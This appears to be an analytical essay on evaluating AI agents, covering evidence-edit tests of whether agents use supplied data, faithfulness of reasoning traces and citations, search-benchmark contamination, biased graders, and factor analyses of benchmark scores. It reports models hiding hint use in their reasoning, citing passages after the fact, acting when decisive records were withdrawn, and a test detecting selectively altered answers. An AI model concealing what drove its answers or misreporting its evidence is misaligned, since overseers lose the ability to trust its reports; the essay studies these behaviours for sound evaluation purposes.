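Running an agent repeatedly on the same pages can show that its answers are consistent, but not whether it needed the pages to answer. Suppose two search agents both open Utzon's biography, write "The biography says he studied in Copenhagen" and correctly answer "Copenhagen". The evaluator then changes the city in the biography to Oslo and runs both agents again. One now answers "Oslo", while the other opens the same page and still answers "Copenhagen". Their first traces were identical, so the evaluator could not have found this difference without editing the page.

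### What a single run can establish

Kate Zhang and Yuante Li make this a general argument in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*. They call an answer evidence-grounded if it changes when, and only when, the supplied evidence changes. They point out that for any trace and answer, we can describe two agents that produce exactly that trace and answer on the original data but respond differently when the data is edited. A grader that sees only the original run has the same input for both agents, so it must give them the same score.

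The proof is correct, but it shows only that such a pair of agents is possible, not that both kinds are equally common. A trace can still make grounding more or less likely. Zhang and Li asked each agent to report whether the data supported its answer. When they reversed the evidence, 61% of the Claude agents' runs followed it and 30% kept the original answer. Full support was the verdict in 84% of the runs that followed the evidence and only 13% of those that kept the old answer. Within these two groups, a report of full support therefore raises the probability that the answer followed the data from 67% to about 93%:

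(0.61 × 0.84) / (0.61 × 0.84 + 0.30 × 0.13) ≈ 0.93

These reports were probably so informative because the reversed data conflicted with what the agents remembered. On the original data, which benchmarks normally supply, memory and evidence point to the same answer, so an agent that relied on memory could still truthfully report that the data supported its answer.

### Whether written reasoning shows what drove an answer

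*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that an agent's written reasoning often doesn't record what caused its answer, which limits what we can learn from a single run. In one experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example multiple-choice questions whose correct option always had the same letter. On new questions, the models often picked that letter even when it was wrong, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern. In another experiment, researchers at Anthropic put a suggested answer in the prompt. Models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

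Both models date from early 2025, and Barez and colleagues note that hint tests can overstate the problem. A model can use a hint without writing any steps, but it may need the steps to solve a hard problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports from earlier work that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, though a model can keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. This suggests trusting an agent's trace more when the answer depends on an invented fact that the agent had to look up, and less when the question is about a famous architect.

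Deleting a step to see whether the answer changes can give ambiguous results. If the answer stays the same, the model may have another way to reach it. If the answer changes, the step may have mattered, or the gap may have disrupted the model's output because the model would never have written a text with that gap.

A better test of an explanation is whether it predicts what happens after an edit. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds odd behaviour in models' ordinary responses and then edits the prompt to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the system renamed the function's parameters from `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had misled the model. In reasoning models, Karvonen and colleagues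 found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict even with the reasoning in view. Three tools that read a model's internal activity didn't improve the predictions.

Citations are another form of self-report. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) gave models five passages per question and asked for a citation after every sentence. They then copied four words from a model's answer into a passage it had not cited and ran the model again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After the edit, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, although the article was still among the five passages.

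The citation moved to the doctored passage for 13% of claims on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and 3% on a fourth based on other web pages. Search-R1 and ReSearch, two of the agents in the SeekBench comparison, did about as badly as the model they were trained from. The test measures how easily matching words attract a citation. It doesn't catch a model that answers from memory and then cites a suitable passage, so the true rate of unfaithful citations could be higher.

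### Three versions of the same data

Zhang and Li tested agents that analyse data, mainly on BAISBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about published single-cell studies. A single-cell dataset is a large table of how active each gene is in each cell. One question is which gene marks endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels) in human hamstring tendon. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7, and the benchmark's answer is PECAM1.

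Before running any agent, they chose a calculation that the question implies. Here it is a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells, and the data support the option with the highest result. They then made three versions of the file:

- **Intact:** they shuffled the cells and genes and renamed the identifiers. The calculation still picks PECAM1.
- **Withdrawn:** they deleted PECAM1 from every part of the file. The calculation is now impossible for that gene, so the data don't settle the question.
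- **Reversed:** they swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell. The calculation now picks PAX7.

Other questions required different edits, such as removing a group of patients or reducing the number of cells of one type. Zhang and Li repeated the calculation on every edited file to verify that the edit had worked. Without this check, an evaluator would know that an answer had changed but not whether it should have. Zhang and Li also dropped four candidate questions because even the original data didn't support the benchmark's answer.

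An edit can also leave clues that the evidence was changed. During development, one agent discovered a swap from a file name stored in a compressed file's header. Zhang and Li therefore ran every version, including the original, through the same program, which removed such clues and any precomputed summaries of the old evidence.

The intact version is a control, and Khan and Bhuyan show why one is needed. In one variant of their test, they planted words in a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence. Without the planted words, the model cited the passage somewhere in its answer 100% of the time, because they had selected passages that it already cited. With the planted words, the rate was 79% to 90%, which could be mistaken for frequent unfaithfulness without the control. In Zhang and Li's test, the Claude agents' answers on the intact version matched their original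 answers 98% of the time, the same rate as for two runs on the unedited file.

### Evidence-grounded accuracy

Zhang and Li combine the results in a measure called evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA). A correct answer counts only if the same agent also responds to both harmful edits:

EGA = P(*A* and *W* and *F*)

*A* means that the agent answers correctly on the original data. *W* means that it gives a different answer, or says the data can't support an answer, when the evidence is withdrawn. *F* means that it switches to the newly supported answer when the evidence is reversed. Knowing the answer in advance doesn't lower the agent's score as long as it changes its response when the evidence changes.

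The same runs also suggest how the agent reached each correct answer. The last column covers all 16 runs on the PECAM1 question, which came from six agents and were all correct on the original data.

| Evidence withdrawn | Evidence reversed | Likely route | PECAM1 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts | Follows | Derived from the data | 3 |
| Keeps its answer | Follows | Elimination | 2 |
| Reacts | Keeps its answer | Responds only to missing evidence | 0 |
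| Keeps its answer | Keeps its answer | Recall | 11 |

A fifth group, empty here, is for agents that respond to the reversal with some third option or no answer.

Accuracy on this question is 16/16 and EGA is 3/16. All three grounded runs came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which still chose PECAM1 after the deletion because it had to choose something, but reported that the data couldn't support the answer. Claude Opus 5.5 also detected the deletion, writing that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list". It chose PECAM1 as "the only option left", marked the data as partly supporting it, and chose it again when the data pointed to PAX7.

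The names of the routes are interpretations. Elimination makes sense here because the other three genes are well-known markers of other cells, so an agent can rule them out without measuring PECAM1. But depending on how the agent ruled them out, elimination may involve careful use of the data, which EGA does not credit.

### 95% accurate, 41% evidence-grounded

Zhang and Li ran three Claude models and two GPT models three times on each version of 18 questions. The agents had no web access, and in the condition without data they received only the question and some background.

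| Model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed data | EGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| **Claude average** | **95%** | **83%** | **61%** | **41%** |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

Haiku was the least accurate agent but had the highest EGA. Some of its lead is an artefact, because the withdrawal condition accepts any change of answer. An agent that guesses at random once the evidence is gone will usually meet it. Zhang and Li also report a strict variant, in which the agent must state that the data can't support an answer, and every agent scored between 17% and 28% on it.

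The withdrawal test is hard to interpret because the agents had to pick one of the listed options, so it was sensible to keep the most plausible one. When Zhang and Li added the option "The provided data are insufficient", the Claude agents chose it in 57% of runs with withdrawn evidence and never on the original data. The share of credit they earned for the old answer fell from 77% to 31%. Much of their apparent stubbornness therefore came from the answer format. The 41% figure would probably be too low for the same agents on questions that let them abstain.

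The new option made less difference with reversed evidence, where credit for the old answer fell only from 30% to 21%. Reversing the evidence is the better of the two tests because the data then support a definite answer that the agent can give. On that test, the Claude agents followed the evidence in about six runs out of ten.

These figures are all imprecise. Task-level resampling gives Opus a 95% interval of 39% to 80% for following reversed data. Zhang and Li selected the 18 questions from 193 by keeping only those that a single calculation could decide, so the 18 may not represent the rest of the benchmark. More accurate agents tended to have lower EGA, but with only six agents, including one on a third scaffold, this could easily be chance. The gap between accuracy and EGA appeared in every agent and is large enough to hold despite these problems.

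### Hiding the gene names

An agent may ignore reversed data because it can't analyse them or because it already has an answer in mind. To separate these explanations, Zhang and Li took ten tasks and replaced every gene name in the data, question and options with a meaningless code. The evidence was the same, but the agents could no longer use what they knew about genes such as PECAM1. The table gives the Claude agents' results.

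| | Real names | Hidden names |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without data | 87% | 27% |
| Correct with data | 94% | 91% |
| Followed reversed data | 58% | 93% |
| Credit for the old answer after withdrawal | 79% | 52% |
| EGA | 39% | 69% |

Without data, the agents' accuracy fell to roughly the 25% expected from guessing among four options. With data, they were nearly as accurate as before, so they could do the analysis. They also followed the reversed evidence almost every time. This is the strongest evidence in the study that prior knowledge competes with the data. The GPT models changed in the same way.

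The remaining gap between 93% and 69% comes largely from elimination. After Zhang and Li deleted the coded gene, agents measured the other three, found that none fitted and chose the fourth. They had no memories to draw on, so they must have reached the answer from the data and the list of options. Here EGA clearly underestimates how much the agents used the evidence.

Prior knowledge can also help an agent read evidence. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the openings of 100 Wikipedia articles, wrote 12 questions about each, and made ten copies of each article with invented names, numbers and dates. All nine models they tested did worse on the invented versions when a question required reasoning and its answer depended on the replaced details. But when they got such questions wrong on these versions, they rarely gave the answer from the real article.

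So familiar material made reasoning easier, but the models were not simply reciting what they had memorised. This fits the earlier suggestion that a network for evidence use might need a positive link with background knowledge. The result is weaker evidence about recall than the reversed gene data, because a model reading about an invented space programme has little reason to answer with a fact about Apollo. The reversed gene data kept the familiar names but contradicted what the models knew about them.

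An agent can also ignore missing evidence when it has nothing to recall. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested agents on tasks such as issuing refunds, using fictional customers and records. In 43 tasks they made one decisive record unavailable. Three agents then acted much less often, but still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of runs. In 65 of the 66 runs where they acted, the agents had called the affected tool. No agent could have remembered a fictional refund record, so ignoring withdrawn evidence doesn't by itself show recall. It may instead come from a habit of finishing the task. This is another reason to treat the last route in Zhang and Li's table as a pattern of behaviour rather than an observed cause.

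### When it is reasonable to distrust the data

A good biologist who opened a file showing PAX7 as the marker of endothelial cells would suspect the file. Suppose an agent is 99.9% sure of the textbook answer before it looks, and 1% of datasets have mislabelled columns that would produce the reversed result. If the textbook is wrong, assume the data would show that result 99% of the time. After seeing the reversed data, the odds in favour of the textbook are

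(0.999 × 0.01) / (0.001 × 0.99) ≈ 10

The agent should still be about 91% sure of the old answer. In one of their tasks, Zhang and Li altered the data so that RHO, a gene for a light-sensitive protein, appeared active in the retina's cone cells instead of its rod cells. Claude Sonnet 5 concluded, essentially correctly, that "the RHO column looks mis-annotated" and answered "from known biology, not from the RHO data".

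Zhang and Li accept that distrusting data can be good practice, but reply that in most runs that kept the old answer, the agent never mentioned a conflict. They also note that agents followed biologically ordinary reversals, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, only slightly more often than reversals overall (67% compared with 61%). They add that the agents doubted only the data that contradicted the expected answer.

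The silence is weak evidence because written reasoning often omits what drove an answer. *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, a 2026 paper, classified models' reasoning about sources that opposed their views. Claude's reasoning included an argument that the source was misinformation in 65% of cases, whereas GPT-4o's typical failure was to override the source without mentioning it. An agent whose reasoning doesn't mention a conflict may still have rejected the data because of it.

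The comparison of 67% with 61% is also weaker evidence than it looks. The 67% is an average over seven questions, and no Claude run followed the reversal on two of them. Zhang and Li acknowledge that one of those two, and one of the other five, permit a second valid analysis. Without these two ambiguous questions, the Claude agents followed ordinary-looking reversals 80% of the time, compared with 58% for the other 11 questions. We would expect this difference if implausible data made the agents suspicious. Five questions are far too few to establish that it did, but they don't support the reply either.

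Hiding the gene names can't show whether an agent is stubborn or careful, because it both stops a stubborn agent from relying on memory and removes a careful agent's reason to distrust the data. The underlying problem is the same as in the dispute about Oslo. The hamstring question asks which marker "was used to identify" the cells, and the published study's answer is still PECAM1 even after the file is changed. An evaluator could instead ask which option the data support and then which option the agent believes is true. An agent that answered "PAX7" to the first question and "PECAM1" to the second would have understood the evidence and rejected it, while one that answered "PECAM1" to both would have failed to report what the data showed.

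The low EGA is still a problem, because a benchmark for discovery is supposed to show that agents can learn from data, including data that contradict current beliefs. An agent that always gives the textbook answer will usually be right, but it will miss the rare dataset that should change that answer.

### Graders that prefer the old answer

A benchmark that keeps its original answer key will mark an agent wrong for following reversed data. Zhang and Li measured this with the flip AUC, the probability that a run following the reversed data scores higher than one that doesn't, with ties counting as half. A good grader would have a flip AUC near 1, but the benchmark's official score had a flip AUC of 0.11.

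LLM judges did no better, even though they also read the analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.12 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored 0.10. Zhang and Li had given them the original key without telling them about the edits, as a benchmark would. The two judges' ratings agreed closely (α = 0.89), so comparing them would not have exposed the fault.

In another task, Zhang and Li removed the cells from teeth with deep decay and asked which gene becomes more active there. Agents on three scaffolds each stated that the file contained no cells from such teeth, then gave the expected gene because of its known function. The Opus judge gave each answer 7 out of 10. When Zhang and Li told it that matching the key wasn't enough and that the agent's own analysis had to support the answer, it gave each one 3. With that instruction, the flip AUC rose to 0.83 for Opus and 0.73 for GPT-5.6-Sol, although both judges still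 gave some credit to answers whose evidence had been removed.

The opposite error appeared on four synthetic genetics problems from a second benchmark, GeneBench-Pro, where agents had little to remember. On one problem, Opus estimated a difference of 1.87 when the true value was 2.40. After Zhang and Li swapped the two groups, it answered −1.87 when the true value was −2.40. Its answer followed the swap exactly, but both estimates fell outside the permitted error, so it scored zero each time, just like an agent that had ignored the swap.

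### Searching or confirming

The same question arises on a larger scale with search agents. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports three tests of BrowseComp, a popular set of questions that should require long searches. The first removes the agents' tools, the second restores the tools but removes the supporting evidence, and the third traces where the agents' search queries came from.

Without tools, the best model on BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5, answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts (pass@4). Its average success rate per attempt could therefore be anywhere from 11% to 44.5%. Across six models and four benchmarks, pass@4 without tools averaged 38.9%.

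A result like this shows that memory *could* have produced many of the answers. It doesn't show that memory did produce them when the agent had tools. An agent may know that Utzon studied in Copenhagen, look it up anyway, and be ready to change its answer if the biography disagrees. Let *a* be accuracy with tools and *b* accuracy without. If searching doesn't jog the agent's memory, recall and guessing can account for at most *b*, so

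*a* − *b* ≤ share of questions answered from evidence ≤ *a*

For the Claude agents on the single-cell questions, this gives a range from 12% to 95%. The baseline rules out very little when *b* is high, so Zhang and Li needed the edits.

Changing the evidence is a more informative test when the model scores low without any. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) compared two models that could write the final answers for a search system. Without any retrieved text, DeepSeek matched the reference answer exactly on 36.65% of 3,869 questions and Qwen3-32B on 18.58%. The researchers sensibly chose Qwen3-32B, so that better searching would show up in the score. They also took its result as confirmation that its correct answers depend on the evidence, but quite a few may not, since it answered 18.58% of the questions correctly without any.

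#### Removing the supporting pages

For its second diagnostic, *LiveBrowseComp* used a version of BrowseComp with a fixed library of documents. It removed every document that supported the answer, leaving irrelevant pages and misleading ones that looked relevant. Average pass@4 across six models was 26.1% without tools and 6.2% with search over the remaining documents. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

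*LiveBrowseComp* interprets this as a sign that agents use search mainly to confirm what they already suspect, and go wrong when they can't. That may be right, but the result also counts against the simplest account of memory's role, which is that agents ignore what they retrieve and answer from memory. If they did, removing the evidence would have left them near 26%. Instead, they lost most of the answers they could give from memory, so the search results must have had a strong effect, though often a bad one.

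The instructions could explain part of the fall. Models without tools were told to make their best educated guess when uncertain, while the default prompt for searching included an instruction to avoid unsupported speculation. A model that followed both instructions would answer from memory when it had no tools and withhold those answers when it could search, which is roughly what we want from an agent that uses evidence. To show whether models were following instructions or being misled, the developers would need to report how many failures were wrong answers and how many were refusals to guess.

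Question format may also explain why this result differs so much from Zhang and Li's, where agents kept 77% of the credit after withdrawal. Their agents could work backwards from four answer options, which BrowseComp questions don't provide.

In the third diagnostic, more than half of the agents' queries began with information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning instead of a search result. When agents did retrieve supporting evidence, they mentioned it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. Both numbers are hard to judge, because a good researcher also searches on hunches, and an agent can use a page without mentioning it, as in the earlier studies of traces.

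#### Facts too recent to remember

The developers then wrote 335 new questions that each depended on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days. They checked that no older page gave the same information. Every model scored below 2% without tools, so nearly all correct answers with tools must have needed a search.

With tools, the 11 models scored 28.0% to 43.2% on LiveBrowseComp, compared with 51% to 77% on BrowseComp. *LiveBrowseComp* reports a drop of 25 to 40 points in its abstract, but the scores in its results table show drops of about 14 to 36 points. DeepSeek v3.2 dropped least, from 51.4% to 37.6%, while GLM 5.1 dropped from 68.0% to 33.9%. A company choosing between these two by their BrowseComp scores would have picked GLM 5.1, which did worse on new facts.

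The new questions might simply be harder. To check, the developers gave both sets to people with web search, who solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones. This is a good control for general difficulty, but it doesn't show that lost recall explains the whole fall. Background knowledge helps an agent choose search terms and recognise a promising page, and models have less of it for recent events. All the agents also used the same search service, which may cover obscure new pages poorly.

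Claims that the rankings changed need more caution. Scores on BrowseComp had a rank correlation of 0.87 with scores on its Chinese counterpart and 0.74 with scores on the recent questions. With only 11 models, a rough 95% interval around 0.74 runs from 0.25 to 0.93, which includes 0.87, so the difference between the two correlations may be due to chance.

The protection also wears off, because models trained after the developers published these questions in May 2026 may have seen the facts behind them. Anyone who uses the set should repeat the test without tools on each new model, and replace the questions once models start answering them from memory.

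## Statistical models of latent ability

Agents that did well on BrowseComp also tended to do well on the newer questions about recent facts. Both scores may depend on the same ability. Researchers can model this by assuming that a few unobserved abilities produce the scores on many tasks, then estimating those abilities from the scores. If evidence use is a separate competency, this method might distinguish it from recall and general ability.

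### Working backwards from correlations

In factor analysis, each score is a weighted sum of a few latent factors plus an error:

*x* = *λ*₁*f*₁ + *λ*₂*f*₂ + … + *e*

Here *x* is an agent's score on one benchmark, in standard deviations from the average, and *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on are its levels on the factors. The loadings, *λ*₁, *λ*₂ and so on, are how strongly the benchmark depends on each factor, and they are the same for every agent. The error, *e*, covers luck and anything peculiar to that benchmark.

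Suppose a single factor accounts for all the correlations among three search benchmarks, and their loadings are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The correlation between two benchmarks is then the product of their loadings, so the three correlations are 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. Researchers see only the correlations and have to work backwards. For the first benchmark,

*λ* = √(0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56) = 0.9

A squared loading is the share of a benchmark's variance that the factor explains. Here the shares are 81%, 64% and 49%, or about 65% on average.

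This calculation does not show what the factor is. In an exploratory analysis, every benchmark may load on every factor, and the researcher names each factor after seeing which benchmarks load on it most. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher specifies in advance which loadings should be zero, so the data can contradict the theory, which brings the analysis closer to testing a nomological network.

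### Estimating ability from single questions

Item response theory applies the same idea to individual questions, which an agent gets either right or wrong. In the two-parameter version, the probability of a correct answer is

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the agent's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises around that difficulty. With *a* = 1.5, *b* = 0 and *θ* = 1, the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)), or about 0.82. Changing one value at a time shows what each does:

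| Change | Probability of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Less discriminating question (*a* = 0.5) | 62% |
| Harder question (*b* = 1) | 50% |
| Less able agent (*θ* = −1) | 18% |

Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as Land and Bikel (2026) point out in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. They fix the scale by giving abilities an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An ability of 1 on this scale means one standard deviation above the average of the language models in the study, so a model's ability would rise if the researchers added some weak models.

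The Rasch model is a simpler version in which every question has the same discrimination. *CWE-bench* (2026) applies it to the results of agents including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on 250 security tasks. Because every agent attempted every task four times, ranking the agents by estimated ability gives the same order as ranking them by average success rate. But the model also places agents and tasks on a common scale. On that scale, 66 tasks are above the strongest agent's ability, which means that even this agent has less than a 50% chance of solving each one.

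A Rasch model would give the same ability estimate to agents A and B from the first example, who each answered 80 of the same 100 questions correctly. The two-parameter version could rank them differently by giving more weight to some questions, but its data don't include whether an answer came from a page or from memory.

Item response theory can also find faulty answer keys. If more capable language models are *less* likely to give the official answer to a question, that answer may be wrong. Land and Bikel looked for this pattern in the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks. Of the 200 questions flagged most strongly, 95% were mislabelled, according to labels that GPT-5.4 compiled from the judgements of several strong models.

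Using an analysis that assumes a single ability to find mislabelled questions would be risky for a test of evidence use. In Zhang and Li's gene experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least accurate agent but followed reversed data most often. If more knowledgeable agents are generally more likely to insist on the textbook answer, the analysis would flag the reversed questions as mislabelled, even though their answer key would be correct and they would be the most useful questions in the test.

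### One factor behind most of the variance

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a general factor to explain this. In people, the factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in test scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, reports that David Ilić and Gilles Gignac looked for a general factor in 591 language models in 2024 and found one that accounted for 65.6% of the variance, with an average loading of 0.81.

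*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 language models on ten benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. The two studies used different language models and benchmarks, so the higher figure doesn't show that the general factor has become stronger.

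A factor this large is useful for prediction. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, combined a general factor with several narrower ones and chose questions adaptively. After seeing a language model's answers to 16 questions, they could predict its scores on 112 tasks it had not attempted, with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. They already knew from other language models' answers how hard those tasks were. This is good evidence that the method predicts a criterion, in this case scores on unattempted tasks, but it doesn't show which construct, if any, the general factor measures.

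### Why scores might rise together

The general factor could be a broad ability that helps with almost everything, or it could come from overlap among the benchmarks. Haznitrama and colleagues take the high loadings partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. Two multiple-choice science exams would correlate even if the ability behind them were narrow.

Pooling old and new language models can produce a general factor too. Suppose that within each generation, scores on two benchmarks are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 5 points. If the newer generation averages 40 points more on both benchmarks, and we pool equal numbers from each generation, the correlation will be

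400 / (400 + 25) = 0.94

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tested how much progress over time contributes to the general factor. Across 19 language models and five benchmarks, the first principal component, which is similar to a general factor, explained 90% of the variance. After Krakauer removed the linear trend with release date, it still explained 77%. Progress over time therefore accounts for some of the general factor but apparently not most of it.

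Krakauer also reports that on four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after reasoning models arrived. The drop might mean that language models are becoming more specialised, but the last period contains only four models, and Krakauer treats the result as descriptive. Four models can differ along at most three dimensions, so the first component would explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random, and usually much more.

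Shared training data is another possible cause. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and a model trained on more of this text may score higher on many benchmarks, even if those benchmarks require different skills. This is hard to test because developers rarely publish their training data. Model size is easier to study because developers of open models report it.

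### Kearns's structured capabilities model

Kearns argues that the general factor in earlier studies was mostly a proxy for model size. Ordinary factor analysis does not include size as a variable, so if larger language models do better at everything, one factor will capture that pattern. Scaling laws do predict performance from size or computing power, but they don't account for errors specific to one benchmark.

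The structured capabilities model combines the two approaches. Size influences several abilities, and the abilities influence the scores, with some error at both steps:

ability = *w* × log(size) + residual

transformed score = *λ*₁ × ability₁ + *λ*₂ × ability₂ + … + error

Language models of the same size can therefore differ in ability, and models with the same abilities can get different scores. The transformation corrects for guessing and makes the relationship between ability and score S-shaped rather than linear.

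Kearns used results for 4,395 language models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models that closed in March 2025. The scores covered 19 multiple-choice tasks from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard, such as spotting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. All the analyses used five factors. The table compares the S-shaped version with and without size:

| | Comparative fit index (higher is better) | Approximation error, RMSEA (lower is better) | Akaike criterion (lower is better) |
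|---|---|---|---|
| Without size | 0.984 | 0.062 | 222,038 |
| With size | 0.978 | 0.068 | 218,743 |

The first two columns measure how well each version reproduces the correlations among scores, and adding size made both slightly worse. But the Akaike criterion, which combines the likelihood of the observed scores with a penalty for extra parameters, is clearly better with size included.

This shows that knowing a language model's size helps predict its scores. Kearns draws the stronger conclusion that the general factor is illusory. The evidence is that a straight-line analysis without size found one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance, whereas the three largest factors in the structured capabilities model had 41%, 36% and 14%. But the S-shaped version without size gave almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The dominant factor therefore seems to have broken up because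 the curve changed shape, not because size was added.

Other results also suggest that model size only partly explains why performance on different tasks is correlated. Size explained 47% of the variation in the dominant factor, and removing its effect lowered the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48. A general ability could exist even if the dominant factor correlated perfectly with size, because developers may produce that ability by making language models larger. In the structured capabilities model, the three largest factors all rise with size, so there could still be a general factor above them.

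Kearns also tested the method by leaving out each of the 19 tasks in turn and estimating abilities from the other 18. Kearns then learned how these abilities related to the lowest 80% of scores on the omitted task, and predicted the highest 20%. The average squared error, in transformed units, was 1.16 for the structured capabilities model, 1.47 for a method based on principal components, and 3.56 for size alone. The structured capabilities model did better than the principal components method on 12 of the 19 tasks.

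That lead over the rival could easily be due to chance, and Kearns reports that it was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64). A fair coin would come up heads at least 12 times in 19 tosses about 18% of the time. One task, working out when someone was free, accounts for about 70% of the difference in average error. We can conclude only that both methods predict better than size alone.

### How many abilities there are

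*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures using answers to individual questions from the same leaderboard, covering more than 4,000 language models and six benchmarks. The table's last column is the probability, on held-out answers, that the analysis rates a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one.

| Structure | RMSEA | Accuracy on held-out answers (AUC) |
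|---|---|---|
| An unrelated factor for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor only | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A general factor that acts through benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general factor alongside unrelated benchmark factors (bifactor) | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| A general factor alongside correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

They chose a bifactor structure, in which each answer depends on the general factor and on one factor specific to its benchmark. The bifactor structure did well on both measures, although the third structure was very close.

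Good fit was weak evidence that the benchmarks' names describe real abilities, because the more flexible structures still fitted well when Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random. All six structures also underestimated how closely answers to some questions were related across benchmarks, so something else those questions share is affecting the scores.

The general factor rose steadily with model size, while the factors specific to GPQA and BIG-Bench Hard hardly changed. Hardy and colleagues conclude that size brings diminishing returns for complex reasoning. But a specific factor contains only what remains after the analysis removes the general one. If larger language models reason much better and this raises their scores on all six benchmarks, the improvement will appear in the general factor and the specific factors will stay flat.

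They also call the general factor "real and stable", in contrast to Kearns. They found it whichever questions they sampled, so a few unusual questions can't explain it. But an effect of model size would be just as stable, so this result doesn't settle the disagreement.

#### Safety benchmarks

A general factor can be less dominant than this. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, ran up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. They used the two-parameter model to estimate each language model's ability on each benchmark, then factor-analysed the estimates for the 134 language models with complete data. One factor explained only 47% of the variance, while three explained 77%. One reason is that some safety goals conflict. Language models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, which lowered their scores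 on the benchmark for unnecessary refusals.

The three factors may partly reflect how the benchmarks score answers:

| Factor | Benchmarks | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in reverse, OR-Bench-Hard | Language models as judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A trained text-comparison measure and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Searching for matching text |

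The only two benchmarks scored by text matching form their own factor, and all the benchmarks scored by language-model judges are in another. With so few benchmarks, this could be a coincidence. But AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer both test refusal of harmful requests, and neither is in the refusal factor. Repeating the analysis with every answer scored by the same method would show whether the three factors remain.

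The fitted model can also flag an unusual pattern of answers, such as failing easy questions and passing hard ones. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told language models to be extra cautious on only some questions, this check caught at least 80% of such cases and wrongly flagged 10% of normal ones. The same check might detect memorised answers, if an agent knew the answers to questions too hard for it to research.

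#### Thousands of near copies

The number of language models on a leaderboard can make these analyses look more precise than they are. Hardy and colleagues note that many entries are modified versions of a few base models. Suppose a leaderboard has 4,000 entries in 40 families of 100, and half the variance in scores lies between families. For estimating an average, the effective sample size is

4,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) ≈ 79

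Correlations have a similar problem. If one large model family is good at both sarcasm and counting, the two tasks will look related even if no other family shows the pattern. Land and Bikel reduced this problem by choosing their 114 language models so that no two had answers correlating at 0.8 or more. Hardy and colleagues instead included the contributor as a variable in their later analyses, though not in the comparison of six structures.

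The number of factors also depends on which models researchers compare, so *BenchScope* (2026) argues that a benchmark doesn't have a fixed number of dimensions. For example, if all the models are equally good at arithmetic, no arithmetic factor will appear.

### Separating the model from the scaffold

All these general factors describe language models, but an agent is a language model plus a scaffold. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that we can't simply infer an agent's behaviour from the language model's answers, partly because the scaffold changes the model's input.

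Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, fitted a Rasch model to results from four benchmarks for coding agents and split each agent's ability into two parts:

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ*(model) + *θ*(scaffold) − *b*)))

If a better scaffold adds 1 to an agent's ability, the agent's chance of success rises from 50% to 73% on a harder task and from 95% to 98% on an easier one.

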